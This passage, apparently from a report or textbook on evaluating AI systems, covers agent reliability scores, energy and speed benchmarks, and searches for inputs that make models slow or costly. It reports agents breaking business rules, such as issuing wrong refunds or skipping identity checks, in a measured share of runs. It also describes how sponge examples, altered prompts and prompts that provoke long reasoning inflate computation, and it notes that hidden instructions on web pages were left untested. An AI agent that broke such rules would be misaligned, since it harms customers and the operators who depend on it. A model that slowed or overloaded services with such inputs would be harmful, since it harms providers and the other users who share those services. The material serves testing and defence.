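Because of the cap, an agent whose accuracy rises from 60% to 66% under a disturbance gets the same score as one whose accuracy stays at 60%. The cap also biases the score downward. Even if a disturbance has no real effect, measured accuracy varies by chance, and the formula counts only the falls, so the average score is slightly below 1.

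Dividing by ordinary accuracy makes weak agents look better than a user would expect. A fall from 10% to 9% scores 0.90, the same as a fall from 80% to 72%. In Princeton's averages, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 0.92 for overall robustness, while one with 52.8% accuracy scored 0.85. A buyer should look at accuracy under the disturbance as well as the ratio.

Small samples matter here as well. GPT-5.5's environment score of 0.919 on τ-bench means its accuracy fell from 79.5% to about 73%, equivalent to losing fewer than two of the 26 tasks.

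All of these disturbances imitate accidents. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the agent, so an agent with a perfect robustness score could still obey such instructions.

### Confidence and broken rules

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely these scores match the agent's actual success rate, and it has improved considerably in recent models. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so random confidence scores would give 0.5. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. A company that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to a person needs good discrimination. An agent that reports 70% confidence for every task and succeeds in 70% of them is perfectly calibrated,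 but its confidence does not show which cases to pass on.

To assess safety, GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a missing identity check. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.6, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. That average is probably based on only five runs and on the judgement of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

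### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score as

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3,

with the Brier score as the measure of predictability. They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability rose only a little. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to approach a task.

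The two newest OpenAI generations in the study show where the gains came from. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose from 60.3% to 79.5% and reliability from 0.81 to 0.89. Almost two thirds of the gain in reliability came from the Brier score,

1 − the mean of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This score isn't independent of accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.67 if it succeeds 60% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, although it has become no better at judging its own work. GPT-5.5's gain, from 0.695 to 0.844, is about that size. Its discrimination did improve, from 0.57 to 0.72, but higher accuracy alone could explain most of the rise in the Brier score. This supports the researchers' main conclusion, since it makes the true gain in reliability even smaller.

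The comparison also depends on how improvement is measured. Accuracy had much more room to rise than reliability, on which even the worst agent scored 0.69. GPT-5.5 cut the failure rate on τ-bench by 48% and the shortfall from perfect reliability by 40%, which is not a large difference. The evidence from GAIA is stronger, because Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable there than their predecessors, although they were clearly more accurate.

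The GAIA results also had problems, which the researchers fixed for the final version. Agents could reach the correct answers through a file in their working directory or through copies of the benchmark on the web. A missing software component also made them fail every task that involved a spreadsheet, and the consistency measure would have counted those failures as reliable behaviour.

Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might raise or lower the scores. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made agents look more consistent than they are in practice, where developers often choose a higher value for better accuracy. Reasoning models ran on their default settings because users cannot set their temperature, so they were not tested under the same conditions as the other models.

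Rabanser and colleagues also concede that slower progress may still be fairly fast. A linear extrapolation of their first results reaches perfect reliability within three years, but they do not expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Evidence from other studies

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026) found that, on tasks within a model's reach, newer models succeeded more often across repeated runs. This held for all the benchmarks, which included tests of programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, except HealthBench. On three of the benchmarks, the gains were concentrated on harder tasks.

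Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. Suppose a new model raises the success rate in repeated runs of a hard task from 10% to 50%. Its outcome consistency then falls from 0.64 to 0. If a later model raises the success rate to 90%, consistency returns to 0.64. Models can therefore become less consistent for a while as they get better at hard tasks. The success rate is the better measure of progress for someone who needs the task done, but consistency matters more to someone who has to predict which tasks will fail.

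Newer models still vary between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), several agents repeated 50 tasks. Scores changed between runs on 18% of the tasks for the agent called GPT-Sol and on 46% for Sonnet, though the agents began with different mixes of successes and failures, which may explain part of the gap. Each model's average score over all tasks changed by 0.03 or less, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. In a larger set of 87 tasks, about 22% of the variation in Sonnet's scores came from differences between runs of the same task. Running each task once can therefore give a fair average score but a poor picture of which tasks an agent can do.

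Some later work uses the measures but drops the overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps each measure separate, with a minimum for each that testers must set before the runs begin. This prevents a high robustness score from compensating for poor consistency.

Pan and colleagues set a higher standard for claims of reliability, which they say need a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and evidence for the exact system. When a developer changes the model, the instructions or a tool, the affected parts need retesting. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their scores do not measure reliability in the classical sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. They offer their measures as a practical first step because nobody has yet defined the full range of tasks and conditions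 that a general-purpose agent will face.

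## Benchmarks of speed and energy use

A benchmark of speed or energy use is a standard test that runs a system under stated conditions, so that others can repeat it and compare results. Results can differ many-fold depending on these conditions. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models that generate text, images or video in 1,858 configurations, using two generations of NVIDIA graphics processors, the H100 and the newer B200.

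| Condition | Effect on energy use |
|---|---|
| Batch size (how many requests the processor handles together) | large batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5 |
| Task | difficult science questions, answered with step-by-step reasoning, took 25 times as much energy per answer as chat, on average |
| Type of input | text with video took 1.3 to 15 times as much energy per token as text alone |
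| Hardware | at the same speed limit, language models used between 82% less and 53% more energy per token on the B200 than on the H100 |

The task affects energy use mainly through the length of the answers. On one B200, Qwen3-32B generated chat answers averaging 627 tokens at 0.151 joules per token, or 95 joules per answer. Its answers to the science questions averaged 7,035 tokens at 0.312 joules per token, or about 2,190 joules per answer. The energy per token rose partly because long answers take up more memory, so the processor could handle only 128 answers at once instead of 512.

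Input length matters too, especially for agents. NVIDIA (2026) points out that an agent carries a conversation history that grows with every turn.

### Measuring time and energy

Before timing a system, a tester needs to send it some warm-up requests, because the first requests are often slow while the software loads and fills its memory. The tester then times several runs of the same workload and reports the average and the variation between runs.

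Energy is power multiplied by time, so a processor that draws 300 watts for two seconds uses 600 joules. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026), the researchers read the graphics processor's built-in energy counter just before the model began its answer and again after the last token. They repeated each setting ten times. Because the counter updates only at intervals, they had every run generate at least 200 tokens, which took about two seconds. If a counter updates every 0.1 seconds, a reading can be up to 0.1 seconds out of date, which is 5% of a two-second run but half of a 0.2-second run.

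The tester also has to decide whether to include the power that the hardware draws when idle. *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026) subtracts it:

E = ∫ (P_board(t) − P_idle) dt.

If the processor in the example draws 60 watts when idle, subtracting its idle energy gives 480 joules instead of 600. The lower figure is useful for comparing models on one machine, but the owner's electricity bill includes the full 600 joules, plus whatever the machine draws between requests.

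The position of the meter matters as well:

| Meter | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in the graphics processor | that processor and its memory | the rest of the machine |
| Counter in the ordinary processor | that processor and the main memory | the graphics processor |
| Analyser on the power supply | the whole machine | the building's cooling and other machines |

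*TokenJoule* (2026) adds up the energy counters of all the graphics processors in a machine, but this sum excludes the separate switch chips that connect them. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes 50–70% of the power provided in a data centre to graphics processors. If actual energy use is split the same way, the data centre's total use is between 1.4 and 2 times what the processors' counters show.

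Some researchers estimate energy use rather than measure it, by multiplying the running time by the processor's maximum rated power. Processors rarely draw that much, and in the worst case Chung and colleagues found, this method overestimated energy use by a factor of 4.1.

### Why operation counts are not enough

A network's speed and energy use depend on memory access as well as the number of operations. To generate a token, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. It often spends more time waiting for them than calculating, and it draws power while it waits.

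Suppose that a processor draws 150 watts regardless of what it is doing, and that each token adds 0.1 joules for the work itself. With one request, a step takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token:

150 × 0.020 + 0.1 = 3.1 joules per token.

With 30 requests, a step takes 30 milliseconds and produces 30 tokens:

150 × 0.030 / 30 + 0.1 = 0.25 joules per token.

Each token takes the same number of operations but about one-twelfth of the energy. Each user, however, now waits 30 milliseconds for a token instead of 20.

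Batch size can even reverse a comparison. Developers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits (a format called FP8) instead of 16, which makes the arithmetic cheaper but adds conversion steps. In their 2026 study, Chung and colleagues compared the energy use of the two formats, leaving out one model that a software limitation had put at a disadvantage:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Range | Median |
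|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | 13% to 56% more | 30% more |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | 12% less to 32% more | 1% more |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | 29% less to no change | 11% less |

For similar reasons, a model's size can be a misleading guide to its energy use. Phi-3 Small has 7 billion parameters and Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion, yet the 2025 benchmark found that Small could use less energy per answer when the server handled many requests. Mini needs three times as much memory to keep track of each conversation, which limits how many requests it can process at once. In the same benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B used about as much energy on two processors as on one, but considerably more on larger numbers because the processors spent more time exchanging data.

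### How ML.ENERGY chooses a configuration

ML.ENERGY is an open-source benchmark that Chung and colleagues built to measure energy use and to find cheaper ways of running a given model. It works in four steps:

1. The user chooses a model, a set of typical requests and a list of configurations, which differ in the type and number of processors and the maximum batch size.
2. The software runs each configuration and measures its time and energy.
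3. It discards every configuration that another one beats on both time and energy. The remaining ones form the Pareto frontier, the set of best trade-offs.
4. The user sets a latency limit, and the software picks the configuration on the frontier that uses the least energy within that limit.

Measuring the energy of a single answer is difficult because a server works on many overlapping requests, and no meter can separate them. For language models, ML.ENERGY therefore submits all the requests at once and counts only the period in which the batch is full, leaving out the start and end of the run:

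energy per answer = (energy in the full period / tokens generated in it) × average tokens per answer.

If the server uses 30,000 joules to generate 100,000 tokens, it uses 0.3 joules per token, or 75 joules for an average answer of 250 tokens. The benchmark reports energy per answer because some models produce longer answers than others. Mistral Large's answers, for example, were on average 36% longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B, a difference that energy per token would not reflect.

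In the published example, a provider is choosing a configuration for a chatbot that uses Llama 3.1 8B. The provider wants an average of at most 100 milliseconds per token, which is about 7.5 words per second and faster than most people read. The frontier includes configurations on both the H100 and the older A100. Of those within the limit, the one that uses the least energy takes 77 milliseconds per token and uses 44% less energy per answer than the fastest configuration.

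The chosen configuration takes 77 milliseconds because the next one on the frontier takes more than 100 milliseconds. Testing more batch sizes might reveal a configuration in between that uses less energy. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, a limit of 5 seconds leads to a configuration that takes 3.63 seconds and uses 21% less energy than the fastest one.

A provider can expect to save 44% only if it currently uses the fastest configuration. The limit is on an average, so some users could wait much longer for their tokens. The benchmark submits all requests at once to keep the server full, so it does not measure how long a user would queue in normal service. A provider whose limit is on a percentile or on the time to first token would have to retest the chosen configuration with requests arriving at a realistic rate.

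### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, includes waiting time in its server and interactive scenarios. Requests in these scenarios arrive at random times but at a fixed average rate (a Poisson process), so they sometimes come in bursts. At an average of ten requests per second, 16 or more arrive in about one second out of 20. The offline scenario makes all requests available at once and measures only throughput.

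A system's score is the throughput it achieves while staying within the latency limits at the 99th percentile. MLCommons (2026) set these limits for two language models in version 6.0, whose results appeared in April 2026:

| Model | Scenario | Time to first token | Time per further token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 3.0 s | 80 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | 2.0 s | 15 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2.0 s | 80 ms |
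| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms |

In the speed test for GPT-OSS 120B, the model summarises medical articles averaging 5,000 tokens, and its summaries average 1,250 tokens. A summary of that length could take 103 seconds under the server limits and 21 seconds under the interactive limits.

Stricter latency limits reduce throughput because they force the server to use smaller batches. For DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA reported 2.49 million tokens per second in the offline scenario, 1.56 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in the interactive one. But these figures come from several entries, so the limits may not explain the whole drop. For GPT-OSS 120B, NVIDIA's server result was slightly higher than its offline result, which would be odd if both came from the same system with the same settings.

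The latest round of MLPerf Inference, version 6.1, appeared on 16 September 2026 with results from a record 30 organisations, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). It added tests of a coding agent on a small local machine and of a complete document-search system. The search test times the whole process, from finding passages in a collection to writing an answer, so a slow search worsens the result even if the language model is fast. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had raised performance by up to 1.6 times since version 6.0 through better software. A report of a speed measurement therefore needs to state the software version as well as the hardware.

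A related benchmark, MLPerf Power, measures electricity use with an analyser physically connected to the machine. This method does not rely on the processor's own counter, but people who rent machines in the cloud cannot use it. Energy also gets less attention than speed. Digital Matters notes that the MLCommons announcement of version 6.1 included no energy figures or prices.

MLCommons also published the first results of a new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, in November 2026. It tests a system at many levels of load. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two of the results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72:

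| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, total | 804 | 48,929 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 161 | 32 |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 0.2 s | 9.2 s |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 48,929 tokens per second or a first token within 0.2 seconds, but no customer would get both at once. Energy claims need similar caution. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, claims a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt over the previous generation. Throughput per watt (tokens per second per watt, or tokens per joule) depends on the load and on what the power figure includes.

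### Training to a fixed quality

Efficiency includes the time and energy used in training. A fair comparison measures the time or energy needed to reach a fixed quality, since otherwise a developer could get a better result by stopping early. MLPerf Training measures the time needed. In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA (2026) reported training up to twice as fast on Vera Rubin as on its predecessor, Blackwell Ultra.

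In June, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, to the target quality in 2.02 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026). The benchmark covers only a short stretch of training, and training a model fully takes far longer. The run used 8,192 processors, for a total of 276 processor-hours. Comparing times alone favours whoever has the most hardware. If doubling the number of processors cuts a run from 10 minutes to 6, the run uses 20% more processor time and probably more energy.

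Developers can also save energy by changing training settings. *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five small image-processing networks. The researchers varied three settings for each network, such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the learning rate (how much each step changes the model). They tried five new values per setting and trained each version five times, which added 375 training runs to the originals. Counters recorded the energy use of the central processor, main memory and graphics processor.

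Training for more epochs was associated with higher CPU and memory energy use in all five networks and higher GPU energy use in four, but with higher accuracy in only one. Wang and colleagues tried 25 new values for the number of epochs, all within 25% of the default. Eleven significantly reduced CPU energy use. Accuracy stayed about the same in eight of these cases, improved in one and fell in two.

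This suggests that some default settings train for longer than necessary, but the evidence that accuracy stayed "about the same" is weak. With five runs per version, an exact form of the significance test used can detect a difference only if all five pairs of runs differ in the same direction. A small loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed, as in the flower app's blur test. The savings were also small in absolute terms. In one example, a lower learning rate saved about 1,600 joules of graphics-processor energy per training run, less than Qwen3-32B used to answer one science question. It is unknown whether the same changes would help with large language models.

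### Reporting efficiency together with quality

A system can be fast and use little energy but give wrong answers. One way to account for this is to divide the energy per answer by the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a small model uses 100 joules per answer and is right 70% of the time, while a larger one uses 130 joules and is right 95% of the time. The small model uses about 143 joules per correct answer and the larger one about 137. This ratio leaves out the harm that wrong answers do, so it is better to set a minimum accuracy first and then compare energy use among the models that meet it.

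MLPerf accepts a speed result only if the system also meets accuracy targets. For GPT-OSS 120B, a company's system must score at least 82.92% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 74.95% on graduate-level science questions and 84.68% on programming tasks. Because the speed test uses easier work than these accuracy tests, MLCommons also checks accuracy on the science questions while the system runs in its speed-test mode. The average length of the system's summaries must also be within 10% of the reference system's, so that a company cannot gain speed by making the model write less.

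Measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs is still not enough, because a more efficient model may be less robust. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, padding the questions reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-8B about three times as much as that of the larger Qwen3-32B, while altering words reduced the accuracy of both by almost the same amount. The loss of robustness from choosing a smaller model therefore depends on the type of disturbance. However, the two models were trained separately, so the results do not show how compressing a single model affects its robustness.

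Lower precision can reduce robustness without changing any answer on the original inputs. For example, the two-unit flower network from the section on proofs subtracts 0.5 times its second unit's output from its first unit's and answers "rose" if the result is positive. If very coarse rounding changes the 0.5 to 0.7, the original flower, with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, scores 0.15 instead of 0.25, and the answer is still "rose". But at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, which is within the permitted measurement error, the score falls from 0.05 to −0.05 and the answer changes. Because a test on undisturbed flowers would miss this change, developers need to repeat robustness tests, and any proofs, on the compressed model they intend to deploy.

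The comparison of FP8 with 16-bit numbers covered only time and energy. The median saving of 11% at large batch sizes is a reason to consider FP8, but a developer still has to check whether the change reduces accuracy or robustness.

### Applying the results elsewhere

Published results are a poor guide to how another machine will perform unless its hardware, software and settings are similar. Companies tune their MLPerf systems carefully, so a customer who installs the same hardware with standard settings may get much worse results. Comparing results between companies is also difficult. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes the MLPerf version 6.0 results as only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel chose different system sizes, models and scenarios.

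Calculation can fill some of the gaps. *TokenJoule* predicts energy use from a description of the model and published figures for the hardware components. For language models answering requests on a single A100, its predictions differed from the measurements by 3.4% on average. Across 81 runs with a wider range of models, the average error was 9.5%. The predictions are accurate enough to rule out poor configurations before testing, but not to choose between two that differ by 5%.

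Traffic is harder to reproduce. ML.ENERGY measures a full server, while a real service may be almost idle at night and overloaded in the morning. An almost idle server uses more energy per answer because the power that the processor draws regardless of load is shared by few requests. Energy per answer also generally rose as Chung and colleagues increased the overload on a server running Mistral Nemo, which had to suspend requests and resume them later. MLPerf's random arrivals are more realistic than a permanently full server, but their average rate stays constant, whereas requests to a real service may surge when its users start work.

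Benchmarks use typical requests, and the results are mostly averages or percentiles. Rare inputs that take far more time or energy than usual hardly affect these figures, so testers have to search for such inputs.

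## Searching for inputs that make a model slow or costly

Some AI-based systems do far more work on one input than on another of the same size. Benchmarks can reveal ordinary performance bugs because those often slow many requests, but they can miss a slowdown that only some inputs trigger, such as a system taking twenty times as long when a user mistypes a word. Testers therefore search for slow inputs, much as they search for small changes that make a model give a wrong answer.

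### Why the work depends on the input

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) lists the parts of a system whose amount of computation depends on the input. One is early stopping, in which a network calculates its confidence after each group of layers and answers as soon as the confidence is high enough. A sharp photograph of a rose might need only one of four groups of layers, while a confusing photograph might need all four.

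An object detector, such as one that finds pedestrians for a car, first proposes many boxes that might contain an object. Several boxes usually surround the same person, so a further step compares them and removes the duplicates. In the worst case it compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. Some newer detectors skip this step, but a program that tracks objects from frame to frame still has more work when the detector reports more of them.

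The amount of computation a language model uses depends mainly on the length of its answer, which is hard to predict from the length of the question. A question of a few words can lead to an answer several pages long.

### From sponge examples to software tests

Research on this problem began around 2020. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), early work showed that small changes to an input could force a network with early stopping onto the path that requires the most computation. Sponge examples, which followed in 2021, are inputs that a search program builds to use as much time or energy as possible. Gu and colleagues report that these inputs often increased both time and energy use by a factor of about 30 in language models. In one demonstration, an online translator took 6 seconds to respond instead of 1 millisecond.

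Sponge examples had much less effect on image models than on language models, where most of the effect came from the number of tokens. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a sponge image leaves fewer zeros to skip. A later study could not reproduce the original results and found that energy use rose by at most about 3%.

DeepPerform and LLMEffiChecker, two tools with two designers in common, then applied the idea to software testing. *DeepPerform* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested image classifiers that stop early or skip some of their layers. It separates performance testing from correctness testing because a wrong answer need not take longer than a right one, so a tester who collects misclassified images may never find one that is slow to process.

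DeepPerform starts from an ordinary picture x and looks for a barely visible change that makes the network work much harder. If g(x) is the number of arithmetic operations the network performs, the aim is

g(x′) ≫ g(x), with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

This amounts to a metamorphic relation in which two pictures that look the same to a person should need about the same amount of computation.

The tool counts operations because measurements of time and energy vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues checked this substitute on a small embedded computer. The correlation between operations and time or energy ranged from 0.48 to 0.99, depending on the network and the processor. The count can replace timing at the top of this range but is only a rough guide at the bottom, so a tester should still time the worst pictures on the real device.

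DeepPerform trains a second network to change input pictures, and the trained network can then make each test picture in 6 to 10 milliseconds. The changes increased the tested model's number of operations by up to 552%, or to about 6.5 times the original.

Even random changes to its inputs can make a model use more energy. In a preliminary experiment, five networks ran on a phone with enough charge to classify 10,000 ordinary pictures. When the pictures were altered at random, the same charge lasted for only 3,576 to 6,332 of them. A noisy camera might have a similar effect, so it makes sense to record time and energy as well as accuracy during a robustness test.

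### Slowdowns from one changed character or word

In *LLMEffiChecker*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that slow down models that generate text. A 2022 version covered only translation, and this one added tests of two models that complete sentences and one that writes code. They also found that about 63% of 20,543 public models had settings that allowed outputs of more than 300 tokens. Developers set such high limits to stop a model that would otherwise never finish, and ordinary requests rarely come near them.

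The tool takes an ordinary sentence, makes one to three small changes, such as a typing error or a replaced word, and keeps the version that produces the longest output. Some variants need access to the model's internal calculations, while others need only its outputs. In one example, one extra character raised the response time of a German–English translator from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

For comparison, Feng and colleagues ran four existing tools that look for wrong outputs. The table shows the average increase in response time on an ordinary processor at the smallest setting. For LLMEffiChecker, this setting means one changed character or word, and each range covers its six variants.

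| Model | Task | LLMEffiChecker | Correctness test that slowed the model most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | translation | 147% to 3,154% | 19% |
| U-DL | translation | 261% to 655% | 16% |
| T5 | translation | 86% to 352% | 7% |
| MarianMT | translation | 34% to 235% | 1% |
| AllenAI | translation | 27% to 226% | 2% |
| FairSeq | translation | 12% to 33% | under 1% |
| LaMini-GPT | sentence completion | 764% to 2,539% | 867% |
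| Flan-T5 | sentence completion | 330% to 1,241% | 86% |
| CodeGen | code | 321% to 578% | 287% |

Correctness tests can find inputs that slow some models, although Feng and colleagues conclude that they cannot find inputs that affect efficiency. That conclusion is nearly right for translation, but one correctness test slowed LaMini-GPT more than the weakest variant of LLMEffiChecker did, and another made CodeGen almost four times as slow. A team that already runs correctness tests on models like LaMini-GPT and CodeGen could find some slow inputs by recording how long each test takes.

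The paper gives several ranges for the slowdown, and they do not agree:

- The abstract gives an average of 325% to 3,244% from one changed character or word. Neither figure matches an average in the detailed results.
- The introduction gives 322% to 3,154%. The upper figure is the Helsinki-NLP average in the table above.
- The list of contributions gives 291% to 12,536%. Even with three changes, no model's average response time rose by more than about 4,700%, so the upper figure can only describe individual sentences.
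- The results section gives 100% to 776% for translation, 547% to 1,890% for sentence completion and 321% to 578% for code. These are close to what one gets by averaging over the models for each task.

The claim of a slowdown of 322% or more is not true of every model, since one change slowed FairSeq by only 12% on average. The ranges for each task are the best summary, although one model, Helsinki-NLP, accounts for much of the translation range. The variant that slowed translation most did so by about 745% on average, but by only 263% without Helsinki-NLP.

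The limit on output length also affects these figures. If a translation normally takes 20 tokens, an input can make it at most 25 times as long when the limit is 500 tokens, and at most five times as long when the limit is 100. Gu and colleagues therefore attribute the size of these increases to the settings as much as to the method. The nine models were also small, so the results do not show how a large current model would behave.

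As with searches for wrong answers, the slowest input found gives only a lower bound on the worst case. An upper bound requires a proof that no input can use more than a given amount of time or other resources.

### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can generate thousands of tokens for a question with a one-word answer. In their survey of March 2026, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which such models reasoned at length, and repetitively, about 2 + 3. They call excess output "overthinking" if it still concerns the task and the model stops normally, and "unbounded drift" if the model loses track of the task or falls into a loop from which it may not stop by itself. Testers need different measurements for the two because overthinking may leave the answer correct and only raise the cost, while drift also produces repeated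 text and answers that reach the output limit.

Ordinary use can also overload a service. When DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1, traffic was heavy and long reasoning took more computation than expected. Together they used up the available computing capacity and disrupted the service.

The September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues describes a study in which prompts designed to provoke long reasoning produced about 18,800 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries. The study also reports a factor of 287, but that is the ratio of output length to prompt length, not the increase over ordinary output.

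An agent's costs also add up across its calls to tools and other models. In another study in the September survey, chains of tool calls grew beyond 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times as much as usual, yet the agents still completed their tasks. A test that checks only the final result would count these runs as successes. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers know little about how much each part of an agent, such as its memory, adds to the total cost, and have no standard way to measure it.

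### When a slower model becomes a failing system

Gu and colleagues see the same mechanism behind most of these cases and call it intermediate-work amplification. An input of normal size, sent with normal settings, gives a later step an unusually large number of things to process, such as boxes, tracked objects or reasoning steps. They measure the effect with an amplification factor:

AF = M(x′) / (median of M over comparable ordinary inputs),

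where M can be a number of boxes or tokens, a time or an amount of energy. The ordinary inputs must match x′ in task and length, and the tester has to define them in advance. Otherwise the result could depend on which inputs the tester happened to pick.

The choice of M matters a great deal. In one test, an altered picture raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, a factor of 188, but total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.7.

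This leads to the survey's central question of when a slower model makes the whole system fail. Suppose that a system's steps run one after another and that one step normally takes a share f of the total time. If this step becomes A times as slow, the total time grows by a factor of

A_total = 1 + f(A − 1).

A car's camera system might take 20 milliseconds to process each picture, including 2 milliseconds for tracking, and have a deadline of 50 milliseconds. If tracking takes 10 times as long, the total rises to 38 milliseconds and the system still meets its deadline, but at 20 times as long the total is 58 milliseconds, which is too late. The system misses its deadline once tracking takes more than 16 times as long as usual.

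One published method slowed tracking by an average factor of 454 but the whole camera system by only 28, as the formula predicts if tracking normally takes about 6% of the system's running time.

Existing limits can also make a slowdown harmless. An independent study re-tested four methods of overloading detectors and found that YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to the comparison step, and the newer YOLOv8 at most 8,000. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed below half a second with YOLOv8. The researchers calculated that on a graphics processor, no achievable number of boxes would make processing exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The altered pictures also did not work on other versions or sizes of the same detector.

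In a shared system, a modest increase in work can cause long delays. Gu and colleagues describe a device that classifies easy pictures itself and sends doubtful ones to a server. Altered pictures raised the server's load by a factor of 2.2. Because the server was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile response time for other users rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

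The consequences of a delay depend on how the system handles late results. In a simulation, slowing a car's camera system led to crashes in about 95% of runs. If the car instead stopped safely whenever its camera system fell behind, the same delay would only interrupt the journey.

### Long requests on a shared server

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that requests designed to produce very long answers barely delayed other users sharing the same processor. The researchers ran the model Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor with vLLM, a widely used serving system, and a batch size of 16. When 50% to 75% of the requests were designed to run long, the time to first token for the other users rose by only about 3% to 5.7%.

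Continuous batching explains this. With static batching, a server takes a group of requests and admits no others until the longest one is finished. If 15 of 16 answers need 100 tokens and the last needs 4,000, a new request waits up to 4,000 steps. With continuous batching, the server can change the group after every step, so new requests can replace the 15 short ones after 100 steps while the long request occupies only one place.

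Wang and colleagues also derive a bound. If the server has B places, spare capacity and enough memory, one long request delays another user's first token on average by at most

T_prompt / B,

where T_prompt is the time needed to process the long request's prompt. If that takes 0.8 seconds and there are 16 places, the average delay is at most 0.05 seconds. The length of the answer does not appear in the bound at all.

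After the first token, the other users' responses did slow slightly, with each further token taking about 5 milliseconds (roughly 7%) longer. At every step, the processor has to read the stored data for all active requests, and long answers add to this data.

The experiment used one model on one processor, and the protection works only while the server has spare memory. Wang and colleagues show that requests can still overload the scheduler.

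Continuous batching doesn't stop longer answers from raising the provider's costs either. If three quarters of the answers grow from 250 to 4,000 tokens, the average answer becomes about 12 times as long. The provider has to generate all of those tokens, even if the other users all get quick replies.

### Limits on work and what they cost

DeepPerform and LLMEffiChecker suggest training a program to recognise and reject inputs that make a model slow or costly. This may not work against inputs designed to evade detection. In one study cited by Gu and colleagues, detectors missed more than 98% of the prompts that caused long reasoning.

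Other methods encourage a model to be brief. One shortened the reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Such methods shorten answers on average but do not guarantee that any particular answer will be short. Zhang and colleagues found that most remedies for overthinking work this way, and that researchers developed them to save money in normal use.

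Only a limit that the software enforces while the system runs provides a guarantee, and it works without having to decide whether a request is malicious. But the limit has to come before the slow step. One popular detector program keeps at most 300 objects per picture by default, but it applies this limit after comparing the boxes, so the comparison takes just as long. The limit helps only later steps, such as tracking.

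In another system, researchers limited the number of objects that entered the tracking step. On overloaded pictures, this cut the tracking time from 140 to 13 milliseconds, and additional measures reduced it to 6, but tracking remained inaccurate. At their most aggressive setting, the additional measures also lowered the tracking score on ordinary video from 57 to 15.

Generated text does not have this problem, because limiting an answer's length also limits the work of generating it. Feng and colleagues reject low limits because such limits cut off legitimate answers. They examined 9.6 million pairs of Chinese and Russian sentence fragments from United Nations documents. The median Russian fragment had 42 tokens, so a limit of 42 would truncate about half of the Russian fragments.

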